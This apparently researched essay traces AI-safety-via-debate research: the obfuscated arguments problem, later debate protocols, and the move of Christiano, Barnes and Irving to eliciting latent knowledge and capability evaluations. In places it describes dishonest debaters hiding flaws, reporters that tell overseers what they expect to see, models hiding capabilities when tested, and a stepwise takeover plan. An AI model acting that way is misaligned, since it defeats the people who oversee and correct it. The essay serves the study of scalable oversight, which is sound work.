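The iceberg question had the same problem. The team's diagram of an honest argument about three icebergs had more than 20 claims, and only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had been asked about one particular claim. To avoid that, they would have had to rebuild part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air. A physicist can answer the question in a sentence or two, but defending every step to a layperson against a hostile opponent takes a far longer argument.

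### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes whose values nobody has published. Factoring a number like this is extremely hard, but fast tests can show that it isn't prime without finding a factor.

In a hypothetical debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself, the honest debater says that it does. They run a primality test, which shows that the number is composite, and give a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has no such factors. They choose a number *X* so that a factor seems about as likely to lie below it as above it, then claim that there is none below *X* and none above it.

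At least one of those claims must be false. But if the honest debater could reliably tell which one, and do so again each time the dishonest debater split the range, they could find a factor in about a thousand such choices. So the honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can give the same reply to the proof that the primality test works.

Barnes and Christiano did not believe that this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look very different. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring an enormous number, so failing to find a mistake is much stronger evidence in the first case than in the second. Judges could also learn to reject arguments like the dishonest one. The example is useful because the flaw is so clearly too hard to find, but it doesn't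 show whether ordinary arguments can hide a flaw just as well without looking odd. Barnes and Christiano thought that they could, and noted that mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

### How strong the evidence was

Irving and others had already pointed out that debaters might be unable to compute their best moves. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language could often create such situations on purpose, and that the result was hard to distinguish from honest play. As far as they could tell, they could do this for every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

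This evidence is suggestive but weaker than a measured result. The team built the examples and judged for itself that they were hard to distinguish from honest arguments. A commenter who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had done so systematically. Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with several of these arguments and "eyeballed them", and that it had not established the problem in a way that other people should necessarily believe. It was also less clear how much obfuscation helped a dishonest debater in free-form debates, where plenty of easier tricks were available.

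In *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, an issue of his AI alignment newsletter, Rohin Shah (2021) took the problem seriously but wasn't sure it would matter in practice. He thought methods for making AI systems robust might also deal with it, though he said he was confused about how the two would interact. By contrast, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) wrote in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the human experiments, and suggested that debaters in some settings are likely to drift towards it. The Bernoulli argument fits that description, but the three examples from December 2020 fit it less well, since the team constructed them to show that obfuscation was possible.

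The commenter who had asked about other experts also proposed letting the honest debater start a new debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The team considered this the obvious next step. But an expert's suspicion may be hard to defend. A physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another is cleaner, without being able to prove it to somebody who has never solved such problems. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might notice that a dishonest argument had avoided a simpler solution using energy, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

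Better results with human debaters would not have shown that debate works for AI systems. Building obfuscated arguments takes practice, and people may not be naturally good at it, but a model trained on a very large number of debates might become good at it.

### From NEXP to MA

The problem also changed what the team could claim in theory. The 2018 result had shown that debate between all-powerful debaters could settle any problem in PSPACE. Such a debate couldn't settle problems outside PSPACE, because anyone with enough memory to hold one transcript can work out who should win by trying every line of play in turn. If a question depends on a calculation whose intermediate results don't fit in the transcript, a dishonest debater can describe those results only vaguely and then change what the description means, which is a mathematical form of the iceberg ambiguity.

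Cross-examination removed that limit. The honest debater can ask a saved copy of the dishonest debater for any single digit of any intermediate result. Since the copy has no access to the rest of the debate, it has to answer as if the dishonest debater had committed to the whole calculation at the start. The honest debater can then trace the inconsistency to a single step, where the judge only has to read a few digits.

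With this addition, debate could settle any problem in NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), a class that contains all of PSPACE. A yes-or-no problem is in NEXP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer could check in a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the question. The proof itself may be exponentially long. The result seemed to mean that a person could judge an answer correctly whenever there was an argument for it whose individual steps a person could follow, even if nobody could ever read the whole argument.

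The proof still assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. The team had hoped that real debaters could manage with less, because a model's own concepts would let it navigate a huge argument without writing it all out. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. They wrote that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, judges can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

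MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who may be all-powerful, writes a single proof of polynomial length. Arthur has a polynomial amount of time to check it and may choose at random what to check. A problem belongs to MA if the following two conditions hold:

- When the answer is yes, some proof convinces Arthur with a probability above 2/3.
- When the answer is no, every proof convinces him with a probability below 1/3.

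Arthur can repeat the check to make mistakes as rare as he likes. MA is roughly NP with a checker who can toss coins. It lies inside PSPACE, and complexity theorists generally believe it's much smaller, so limiting the debaters took away more of the method's power than cross-examination had added.

Debate remains useful for questions whose full arguments are of manageable length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that problems like those in MA, with human judgements as part of the checking, are arguably the ones that matter most for safety. These include cases where a model proposes a plan and gives a long but manageable argument that the plan will work. A commenter on the December post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments and quote from each other's. The team agreed that this would work and said it was close to how they imagined running debate in practice. But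 the debaters' work then grows with the length of the argument, whereas the original hope was that a short debate could settle a question whose full argument was exponentially long.

How much this matters depends on how often a model's knowledge fits into an argument of manageable length. Barnes and Christiano thought that human experts are justified in being 90% confident of far more than they could prove to a layperson at that confidence in a reasonable time. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they often trust those concepts because they have worked before. A model may likewise rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, a debater could defend the rule by stating how well it did on each half of the training data and letting the opponent challenge one half, then a half of that half, and so on. But Barnes pointed out to Filan that a reasonably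 efficient model would have kept the rule and discarded the details, so neither debater could produce the examples needed to show that it had worked.

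## Whether obfuscated arguments ended the work

The obfuscated arguments problem probably ended OpenAI's experiments with human debaters, but it explains much less of the wider lull. Barnes said in 2021 that the team had moved on once they saw the problem as a serious limitation of debate. However, academic experiments had paused before anyone reported the problem, Irving kept working towards debate afterwards, and new experiments began while the problem was still unsolved.

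### What Barnes and Irving said

In April 2021 Barnes told Filan that she was no longer working on debate. She said that the team had looked at some obfuscated arguments, was "sufficiently convinced that this is a limitation", and decided to move on to other things. She added that the work was "really not very solid".

Barnes wanted someone to test properly whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. She also had doubts about the team's mathematical claim that debaters with limited computing power can only establish conclusions in the class MA, which needs just one prover and a checker who tosses coins. The claim is fairly easy to see for an argument that fails if any one step fails. If the opponent has no idea where the flaw is, it might as well pick steps at random, and the checker can do that without an opponent. Barnes found the claim less clear for arguments that offer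 several routes to a conclusion, and said the team still wasn't sure it had got all the proofs right.

The team decided what to work on next based on evidence that Barnes didn't expect to convince outsiders. She still worked at OpenAI at the time, on general safety strategy and a few small machine-learning experiments, so she can't have dropped debate because she changed employers.

Irving, who had hired Barnes at OpenAI, described the same events in an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He recalled that the team quickly found and fixed one flaw after another until it found this one, and "they stuck on that one". He said there was still no good solution. He also expected that any method of scalable oversight could run into the problem once models became much more capable than their supervisors. He included amplification and constitutional AI, in which a model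 criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

Irving was explaining where the research got stuck. He didn't say that obfuscated arguments made people leave or put others off starting. In the same interview he said that he had not fully understood the problem until a couple of years earlier. He had already discussed the difficulty of computing good moves in 2019, so he presumably meant that he had not grasped the extent of the problem. It didn't make Irving himself give up on debate, since in 2022 he was still describing his work at DeepMind as preparation for it.

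### Why one unsolved problem was enough for the team

Barnes's decision makes more sense given why her team studied debate. She told Filan that she mostly didn't expect developers to train AI systems with debate, and thought that Christiano didn't either. She expected them to use something closer to amplification. The team studied debate because it was much easier to try out with people. Imitating an amplification tree of 30 questions takes 30 people, each seeing only one part of the problem, while a debate about the same tree takes two debaters and a judge.

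Barnes assumed that a winning strategy for a dishonest debater would reveal a matching weakness in amplification, so the exact debate rules mattered little to her. Changing them was a way to learn which problems were shallow. New rules seemed to fix evasion and ambiguity, but no change fixed obfuscated arguments. Once the team had found this deep problem, they had little to gain from another year of adjusting the rules.

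Someone who expected to train models with debate would have had more reason to continue. It would matter a great deal to them whether obfuscation wins 5% of debates or 50%, and the team had not measured this. Irving was the one who continued, and Barnes said he was more inclined to think developers would use something that looked like debate.

The weakness seemed to carry over to amplification, so researchers couldn't escape it by going back to that older method. In the comments on the December 2020 report, Barnes explained that amplification's equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting a question that includes subquestions the model can't answer. The person combining the answers can't always tell this from a good split without unpacking the whole tree of subquestions.

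Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find the flaws, or for a way to trust what a model has learned from data, so that debaters wouldn't have to justify it from scratch each time. Barnes and Christiano had been thinking about the second, and wrote that machine-learning experiments or theory would probably suit it better than more experiments on people. That was a good reason to stop the human experiments, but not a reason for everyone else to stop working on debate.

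### Imitative generalisation

The team proposed imitative generalisation, an idea of Christiano's also called learning the prior, as the next step. Debate can check step-by-step reasoning but does badly with the rules of thumb that a model picks up from data, which imitative generalisation was meant to handle.

For example, two debaters might disagree about whether arguments from energy or from forces usually work better on a certain kind of physics problem. Imitative generalisation would go through past problems once, in advance, and record the lessons in a form that people could consult during later debates, so they wouldn't have to go back through every problem whenever such a question came up.

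Barnes illustrated this with pictures of dogs. Suppose that some people know what dogs are but know nothing about breeds, and that they have one set of labelled photographs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. An ordinary image classifier might learn that snow means husky, and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. Imitative generalisation would go as follows:

1. A search process proposes written instructions for labelling the photographs. One version might say that huskies are grey and fluffy with pointed ears, and another that any dog on snow is a husky.
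2. People follow each version on the labelled photographs, to see how often it gives the right breed.
3. People also say how plausible each version seems, apart from how well it fits the photographs.
4. The search keeps the version that does best on both counts.
5. People use that version to label new photographs, and a model learns to imitate them.

In statistical terms, the search looks for instructions *z* with the highest value of

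log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*)

The first term is the prior, which is how plausible people find the instructions on their own. The sum measures how well someone following the instructions predicts the known label *y*ᵢ of each photograph *x*ᵢ. The rule about snow and the rule about fur fit the photographs equally well, so the sum is the same for both and the prior determines which rule is chosen. In ordinary training, the choice would depend on the network's own tendencies, and nobody has much idea what those are.

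The same thing could happen with honesty. A model trained on answers that people have checked might learn to describe the world accurately, or it might learn to work out what its trainers want to hear. If the trainers sometimes make mistakes, the second kind of model will score better than the honest one because it will reproduce those mistakes. Barnes worried that nobody could then say how such a model would behave on questions that people can't check. She hoped that human judgements of plausibility would steer the search towards an accurate description of the world instead.

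For anything more complicated than dogs, the instructions would be far too long for one person to read. People would need amplification or debate to assess them, and Barnes usually pictured debate running on top of imitative generalisation. So debate was still useful in principle, even though the people working on imitative generalisation had stopped developing debate itself.

Nobody had a workable version. One obstacle is that the instructions could be "copy the output of this large neural network", which would fit the data extremely well but again require people to trust a network they don't understand. They need to penalize such instructions whenever a more readable version exists, without requiring plain text for everything. Barnes pointed out that writing down everything learned by AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would be very inefficient, and people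 still wouldn't understand it.

She suggested that the instructions might be a neural network with notes explaining what each part does. The search would adjust the network and the notes together, and keep notes that helped people make correct predictions. If a note described a boat detector as a detector of pointed ears, people relying on it would mislabel the dogs. But this approach comes close to the general problem of interpretability, working out what a network has learned by examining its insides. Barnes told Filan that none of the versions they had in mind seemed likely to work. By April 2021 the team had moved from one unsolved problem to another that was at least as hard.

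### Why the problem doesn't explain the wider lull

OpenAI began its human experiments knowing that real debaters might be unable to find their best moves. The experiments made this problem look more serious, but researchers had already worked on debate for more than two years without solving its general version.

The dates are a bigger problem for the idea that obfuscated arguments caused the lull. If they had, interest should have fallen after December 2020 and recovered once somebody had an answer. OpenAI's experiments fit the first half of this pattern, since they produced nothing after the report on obfuscated arguments. Other work on debate fits much less well. Academic experiments had already paused in 2019, and forum discussion continued for weeks after the report. Bowman's experiment came in April 2022, about 19 months before the first substantial theoretical reply to the report.

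Obfuscated arguments also don't explain the decline of interest in amplification well. One commenter on the December report asked whether they were the main reason interest had fallen so much, but it was already fading before the report appeared. The finding can't have started the decline, though it may have discouraged people from coming back to amplification.

Obfuscated arguments may also have had a slower effect. Newcomers choosing a project in 2021 could plausibly have read that the people who knew debate best had found a problem they couldn't fix, and picked something else. But neither Barnes nor Irving said this happened, and people who never started a project leave little evidence.

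The finding also doesn't explain why nobody checked it. The follow-up experiment Barnes wanted would have been fairly cheap, and she thought somebody with the right background might be able to fill the gaps in the proofs. Researchers would normally follow up on an important claim that its own author calls shaky. Yet the forum record for the rest of 2021 contains no such test and almost nothing else on debate. A shortage of people able and willing to do the work would explain this better than the finding does.

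### Protocols for arguments short enough to write out

Theorists returned to the problem, starting in November 2023 with work on doubly-efficient debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Their model treated human judgement as an oracle, which in computer science means a source that an algorithm can query for an answer in a single step, without access to how the source reaches it.

In the simplest version of their protocol, one debater writes out all of its reasoning in steps that a person could check. The other debater names a step it thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that step. If the reasoning has *T* steps, the honest debater needs computing time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, however much the dishonest one uses. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on *T*. The honest debater has time to check every step, so it can find any flaw.

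All of this depends on the reasoning being short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano had already observed that debaters who can write out their reasoning hardly need a complicated debate, since a model trained to imitate a human checker could read both arguments in full. The 2023 protocol improves on that suggestion because a person makes the decisive judgement instead of a model imitating one.

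The protocol doesn't help when a model reaches its answer by a shortcut people can't follow and an argument they could follow would be enormously longer. Debaters would then have to split the question into parts and explore only some of them. A dishonest debater could answer every part and get exactly one wrong, with neither side knowing which, so the obfuscated arguments problem would return.

Theorists considered a repair in which the honest debater tests whether its opponent is bluffing. In the debate about whether RSA-2048 has any factors, the dishonest debater claims to know that many ranges of numbers contain none. The honest debater can choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of the opponent the same kind of question about the product. If the copy also denies that there are any factors, the honest debater can produce them.

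This works in general only if the honest debater can invent a problem that looks just like the original and whose answer it already knows. It can't do this for some problems built on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is very hard to reverse. The copy might also notice a difference between the two problems and say "I don't know". The theorists couldn't count that answer against it without first showing that the problems were equally hard.

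### Protocols that reject fragile arguments

Later protocols changed which arguments a debater is allowed to make. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, handles questions that debaters can split into parts so that small errors in the parts don't change the overall answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the protocol's guarantees.

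The guarantees for prover-estimator debate hold only on average. If training works, the debaters should be honest on all but a small fraction of questions, but the theory doesn't rule out dishonesty on any particular question. The guarantees also rely on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which every dishonest strategy has some reply that beats it, but the right reply may depend on the dishonest strategy in a complicated way. A stronger result would make honesty a dominant strategy, one that works whatever the opponent does.

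Li and colleagues prove the stronger result for the same class of questions, and for every individual question rather than on average. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into smaller claims and says whether each is true. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand combines these into her overall answer.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the overall answer is to mistakes in the smaller claims. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately.
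3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice then splits that claim in turn.
4. After a fixed number of levels, *d*, a person judges the one claim that remains. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

Their example is an AI agent that has carried out a social science research project. Suppose people would accept one of its statistical assumptions if most of 99 published papers were sound and supported it, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the true number is below 50, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a false claim.

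The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. Each of Alice's smaller claims gets a weight of zero or more, so that any set of mistakes big enough to overturn her answer has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, *ρ*, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so *ρ* = 66/17, or about 3.9.

Bob picks claims in proportion to their weights. If Alice's overall answer is false, her mistakes must be enough to overturn it, so together they have a weight of at least 1 out of a total of *ρ*. He therefore picks a false claim with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*. If he does, the next level also starts from a false claim, and the same reasoning applies again. After *d* levels he has caught her with a probability of at least

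1/*ρ*ᵈ

The table applies this to debates with three levels and 99 claims at each split.

| What Alice claims at each split | Mistakes needed to overturn it | *ρ* | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is enough, and 66 of 99 are true | 17 | 3.9 | 1 in 59 |
| A majority is enough, and 50 of 99 are true | 1 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 must be true, and they are | 1 | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

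With 66 true claims, repeating the debate 134 times gives at least a 90% chance of catching a lie. This takes 134 human judgements, compared with 970,299 for checking the whole tree. The protocol doesn't reduce the number of judgements when every claim has to be true.

An obfuscated argument is usually of this last kind, with many steps that must all be correct. The protocol makes Alice lose if she uses one, but she also loses if she is honest and her only argument is just as fragile. Barnes and Christiano had reached much the same conclusion informally in December 2020, and expected it to rule out using debate for many important decisions.

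Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural because, if every step relies on a fuzzy human judgement, people should be suspicious of a conclusion that a single wrong step would overturn. This argument is convincing for a review of 99 papers, but less so for the security of a computer network, where one overlooked hole can let an attacker in and where developers very much want reliable oversight.

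The protocol also assumes that Alice can find a stable way to split the question and can answer every part correctly, and that the person judging the last claim gets it right. Bob needs much less ability than in the 2018 proposal, because he only has to understand how the argument fits together.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers to questions but no knowledge of how they reach them. Even a checker who sees the whole tree and has an honest Bob's help needs a number of human judgements that grows in proportion to *ρ*ᵈ. The proof assumes that checking each claim at the bottom of the tree requires asking the person a different question.

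This supports the OpenAI team's decision to stop adjusting the rules, at least in an idealised setting. It also suggests that researchers might find a better answer by using some known structure in human judgements, or by finding a way for Bob to exploit the limits on what Alice can compute. Li and colleagues leave open whether any protocol can get past the barrier.

### Whether debaters would learn to play well

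A proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't show that a model in training will find that strategy. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory mostly ignored whether training finds it. In their model, questions arrive one at a time. A proposer answers each question and argues with a responder, and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer. They also don't know how the judge decides, only that the judge belongs to a known set of possible judges.

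In this setting, debaters sometimes learn better by cooperating than by opposing each other. Lechner and colleagues measure each debater by its regret, which is roughly the number of debates it lost but could have won. They construct a case in which two opponents can answer half of the questions wrong even though both minimize their worst-case regret. Two debaters who cooperate to learn what the judge will accept make at most one mistake, however many questions they get.

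They also find that errors by the judge can lead to many more mistakes by the debaters. Let *m* be the number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters would make with a perfect judge, if they choose their moves without randomness. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, in some cases any debaters will make a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *m*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, the number is about *k* plus some smaller terms. A judge who is wrong in 1% of debates could therefore leave a model wrong much more often than that. This matters for debate with human judges, since people in the physics debates often had to be 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

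These are worst-case results for yes-or-no questions with a limited set of possible arguments, and the examples are artificial. They also assume debaters have unlimited computing power, so they concern a different difficulty from obfuscated arguments. A protocol could solve the obfuscated arguments problem and still fail because the models never learned the honest strategy. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when honesty is a dominant strategy than in a Stackelberg equilibrium, but they give no experimental evidence for this.

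## Where the original researchers went

By the end of April 2021, Irving and Christiano had left OpenAI, and Barnes, who was still there, had stopped working on debate. They were three of the four main researchers on the experiments with human debaters. The obfuscated arguments problem gave the team a reason to stop those experiments, and the loss of these researchers helps explain why nobody at OpenAI resumed them. The problem probably didn't cause the departures, since Irving left before Barnes and Christiano reported it, and Christiano said he left mainly to do more theoretical work.

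| Person | Last published debate work at OpenAI | Next post | Next subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | *AI safety via debate*, 2018 | Anthropic | Running the company |
| Askell | *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, 2019 | Anthropic | Training helpful and honest language models |
| Irving | Experiments of 2019, published February 2020 | DeepMind | Language models, as groundwork for debate |
| Ouyang | Experiments of 2019, published February 2020 | Stayed at OpenAI for a time | Training from human feedback |
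| Christiano | Report on obfuscated arguments, December 2020 | Alignment Research Center | Theory, especially ELK |
| Barnes | Report on obfuscated arguments, December 2020 | Strategy work at OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center and METR | Evaluations |

### Departures before and after the December 2020 report

Irving was the first to leave, moving to DeepMind after working on the experiments in the second half of 2019. Christiano then took over as manager of OpenAI's alignment team, and he and Barnes continued the experiments.

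Irving kept working on debate after he moved. When Filan asked in 2022 what had happened to it, he replied that he was still doing it and was "building up towards it". In the 2018 design the judge says nothing until the verdict, but Irving now thought that judges should ask questions and say what they currently believed, in case they had misunderstood something. He expected debaters to learn to invite this, because a debater who thinks she has made good points but isn't sure she is winning can ask the judge while there is still time to correct a misconception. Filan worried that debaters who knew the judge this well could manipulate the judge more easily. Irving answered that he wouldn't feel safe with a strong, malicious debater whose only handicap was a poor understanding of the judge.

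Amodei and Askell left OpenAI around the turn of 2021, about when the report on obfuscated arguments came out. Commenters in a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, quoted the company's statement that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, probably with more research and less product development. The project became Anthropic. Amodei had last published on debate in 2018 and Askell in 2019, so the report is very unlikely to have interrupted their work.

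Amodei may also have seen less need for a method like debate. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Amodei had disagreed in 2018 or 2019 about how models would behave as developers scaled them up. As Irving remembered it, Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well. Irving expected an abrupt change once models became more capable than people, and thought no earlier data could show which direction it would take. Irving was speaking several years later, and he was describing Amodei's views on training, not his reasons for leaving.

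Christiano left at the end of January 2021, between five and six weeks after the report. On 27 April, *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) introduced his new non-profit, usually known as ARC. He wrote in the Alignment Forum copy that he was working alone on theory for the moment and hoped to build a small team.

A few days later, in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, someone asked Christiano why so many people had left OpenAI at once. He replied that he had left largely because he wanted to work on conceptual and theoretical problems, and OpenAI wasn't the best place for that work. He said he had always expected to return to it, and would probably have left sooner if Irving's departure hadn't put him in charge of the alignment team.

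Christiano also said the timing wasn't a complete coincidence. Many of the people he used to talk to at OpenAI had left, so he had less to gain by staying and more to gain from talking to people outside. The upheaval also felt like a good time for his team to change managers, though he said this might have been a rationalisation. He gave much the same account in a later interview with TIME. His doctorate was in learning theory, and he had spent four years on experiments largely because somebody needed to start empirical alignment research. He said the departure of the group that founded Anthropic had affected when he left, but "the biggest thing" was wanting to return to theory.

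Barnes moved away from debate before she left OpenAI. In April 2021 she told Filan that she was "trying to figure out what exactly" she should be doing. She later went to ARC to lead its work on evaluations. Ouyang stayed at OpenAI for a time. He, Jeff Wu and William Saunders worked on the AI-written critiques that OpenAI published in June 2022.

### From debate to a diamond in a vault

ARC's first big question grew out of a hope that had also motivated the debate experiments. Barnes told Filan that Christiano stated the goal of an alignment technique simply, as letting people know everything the model knows. They could then ask a model whether its plan was deceptive and get a true answer. They could also use any knowledge that the model might otherwise exploit for some goal of its own. Barnes was less sure that people needed to know everything, and hoped that they didn't.

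Debate was supposed to supply this knowledge by rewarding each debater for revealing what the other concealed. After the work on obfuscated arguments, Barnes thought that debate was "significantly less powerful than we were hoping" and that researchers would also need something else. In his question-and-answer session, Christiano named some related questions that he thought nobody had written up properly, including what people can verify and how "alien" the knowledge of machine-learning systems will be.

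ARC took up these questions in December 2021 with *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Latent knowledge is information that a model infers because it helps with its task. For example, a model trained only to predict the pixels in the next frame of a video may also infer the positions and speeds of the objects in the scene (Christiano, in a talk abstract that Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*). Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting the model to report this information truthfully, even when people can't check it.

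Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain the problem with a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the doors, traps and robot arms, often in sequences too complicated for people to follow. It chooses what to do as follows:

1. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show after a given sequence of actions.
2. A planning program searches for sequences whose predicted video looks good to people.
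3. The vault carries out the best sequence.

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The video looks fine, but to predict it correctly, the model may have had to represent both the theft and the screen, so the information people need could be inside the model. More cameras would make the trick harder but not impossible, because a thief might fool all of them at once.

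An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, an extra part of the system that reads the model's internal state and answers questions like "Is the diamond still there?" Trainers would teach it on cases where they were sure of the answer and hope that its answers were also true in other cases. But this training could produce either a direct translator, which answers from the information in the model's internal state, or a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

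| What happened | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody broke in | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took the diamond openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief took the diamond and put up a screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters agree in the first two cases, so training on those cases can't distinguish between them. If the trainers include the third case and the screen fools them too, they will mark the simulator's answer as right and the translator's as wrong. Barnes had described the same danger with imitative generalisation.

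ARC's research method was a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter, the breaker describes a situation in which the reporter would give a plainly false answer even though the model has the correct information, and the builder tries again. ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so one counterexample is enough to defeat a proposal, however unlikely the situation. This approach suited a small group without large models of its own, and it fitted Christiano's unusual optimism about theory. In the spring he had estimated a chance of about 50% of finding an algorithm that looks, on paper, as if it should align powerful systems, and said that most people around him thought it much less likely.

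### What ELK implied about debate

The builder proposes debate as one way for AI systems to help people understand more. With enough help, people might notice for themselves when the screen is misleading and could then label the third case correctly. The breaker replies that training assistants to understand science well enough to teach people everything the vault's model has learned might take far more computing power than training the model itself.

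Christiano, Cotra and Xu draw an analogy with protein folding. A more powerful successor to AlphaFold might predict how a protein folds, but a system that could also explain why might be much more expensive to train. One reader quoted the passage in a forum post called *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (IDA is another name for amplification). The objection matters because ARC was looking for a method that cost little more than training the model without oversight. Developers would be tempted to do without the explanations if a system that could provide them cost many times as much.

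This objection differs from the problem of obfuscated arguments because here the debaters might be able to explain everything, but only after training that nobody would pay for. Both problems arise because a model can learn that something is true without learning how to show it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also considered imitative generalisation, but they gave a counterexample in which the model's concepts were so unlike human ones that people couldn't use them.

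A new form of the obfuscation problem appeared when ARC invited proposals from outsiders. One proposal was to look for signs that a reporter contained a model of human beliefs, which a human simulator must have but a direct translator doesn't need. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which the simulator stores its model of people in scrambled form. Unscrambling the model could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, so the test would miss it.

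The OpenAI team had hoped to learn everything a model knows, including conclusions with enormous justifications. ELK had a narrower goal, which *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes as honest answers to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. Christiano argued in his talk abstract that achieving even this would go much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely. But ARC still had no method that withstood the breaker's counterexamples. It described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's.

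In his 2022 interview with Filan, Irving treated ELK and scalable oversight as solutions to two parts of one problem. He said ELK is mostly about whether a model will play the explanation game at all, or will ignore it and deceive people. He worked on the next part, which assumes that developers can get models to make a roughly honest attempt to explain themselves. He wanted to make the game forgiving enough to cope with human mistakes and powerful enough for complicated questions.

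Irving illustrated the difference with a model that has read 100 terabytes of data and drawn a conclusion from all of it. With a solution to ELK alone, the model wouldn't deceive people in basic ways and could tell them simple things about what it was doing, but it couldn't convey its full reasons in the time a person has. A method like debate would pick out the small part of the reasoning most likely to change the person's mind. He thought a full solution needed both ELK and a method like debate, and accepted that the latter could also make AI systems more capable.

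On this view, Christiano's move to ELK was not a reason to drop debate. But it meant that he and Irving, who had invented debate with Amodei, now worked in different organisations on different halves of the problem, and only Irving's half included debate.

### The turn to evaluations

ARC also began testing models for dangerous capabilities. The project, called ARC Evals, later became the separate organisation METR, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, rather than whether it behaves as its developers intend. Testers give a model tasks, often with tools and some freedom to act, and see how far it gets.

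METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Irving discussed one misreading of such figures with 80,000 Hours, the argument that a model trained on tasks of a week or a month could never carry out a years-long plan to take over the world. He replied that this confuses the length of the plan with the length of its steps, because a model might spend a week writing the plan and then need less than a week for each step.

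Christiano told TIME that the argument for evaluations was strong whatever his relations with the laboratories, and that the laboratories were keen on evaluations anyway. He also thought that laboratories would need outside pressure to adopt responsible policies, and that it helped to have people whom nobody saw as "lab partisans". An outside group could provide both without first solving debate or ELK, because testers can often see whether a model has completed a task without needing a judge to settle a long argument about it.

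Some of Barnes's remarks to Filan in 2021 make her later move to evaluations easy to understand, though she was not explaining that move. She wanted developers to understand more about their models before deploying them, and she worried about the period when a model is smart enough to think about deception but not yet good enough to get away with it. She was arguing for interpretability research, but tests before release serve a similar purpose. When Filan asked how her research might turn out to have done harm, one of her answers was that theorists in an "ivory tower" might have neglected practical fixes.

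Testers who suspect that a model is hiding what it can do in an evaluation still face the older problem of finding out what it knows. A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it. Nathan Labenz called this awareness "an open and growing problem" when he introduced his interview with Irving in The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*.

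Irving and Christiano both went on to work at government institutes that test AI models. Irving told Perrigo, a journalist at TIME, that he had seen too little progress on alignment in eight years in industry and had decided to "work on coordination instead". He joined what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, left it for family reasons, and co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that studies scalable oversight, among other subjects. Christiano evaluated frontier models for the US government, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he returned to OpenAI as a board member in September 2026.

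Interest in evaluations came too late to have started the lull. Barnes had already given up debate in April 2021, before she knew what she would do instead. Work on evaluations may later have kept her from returning to debate.

### How a few moves could empty the agenda

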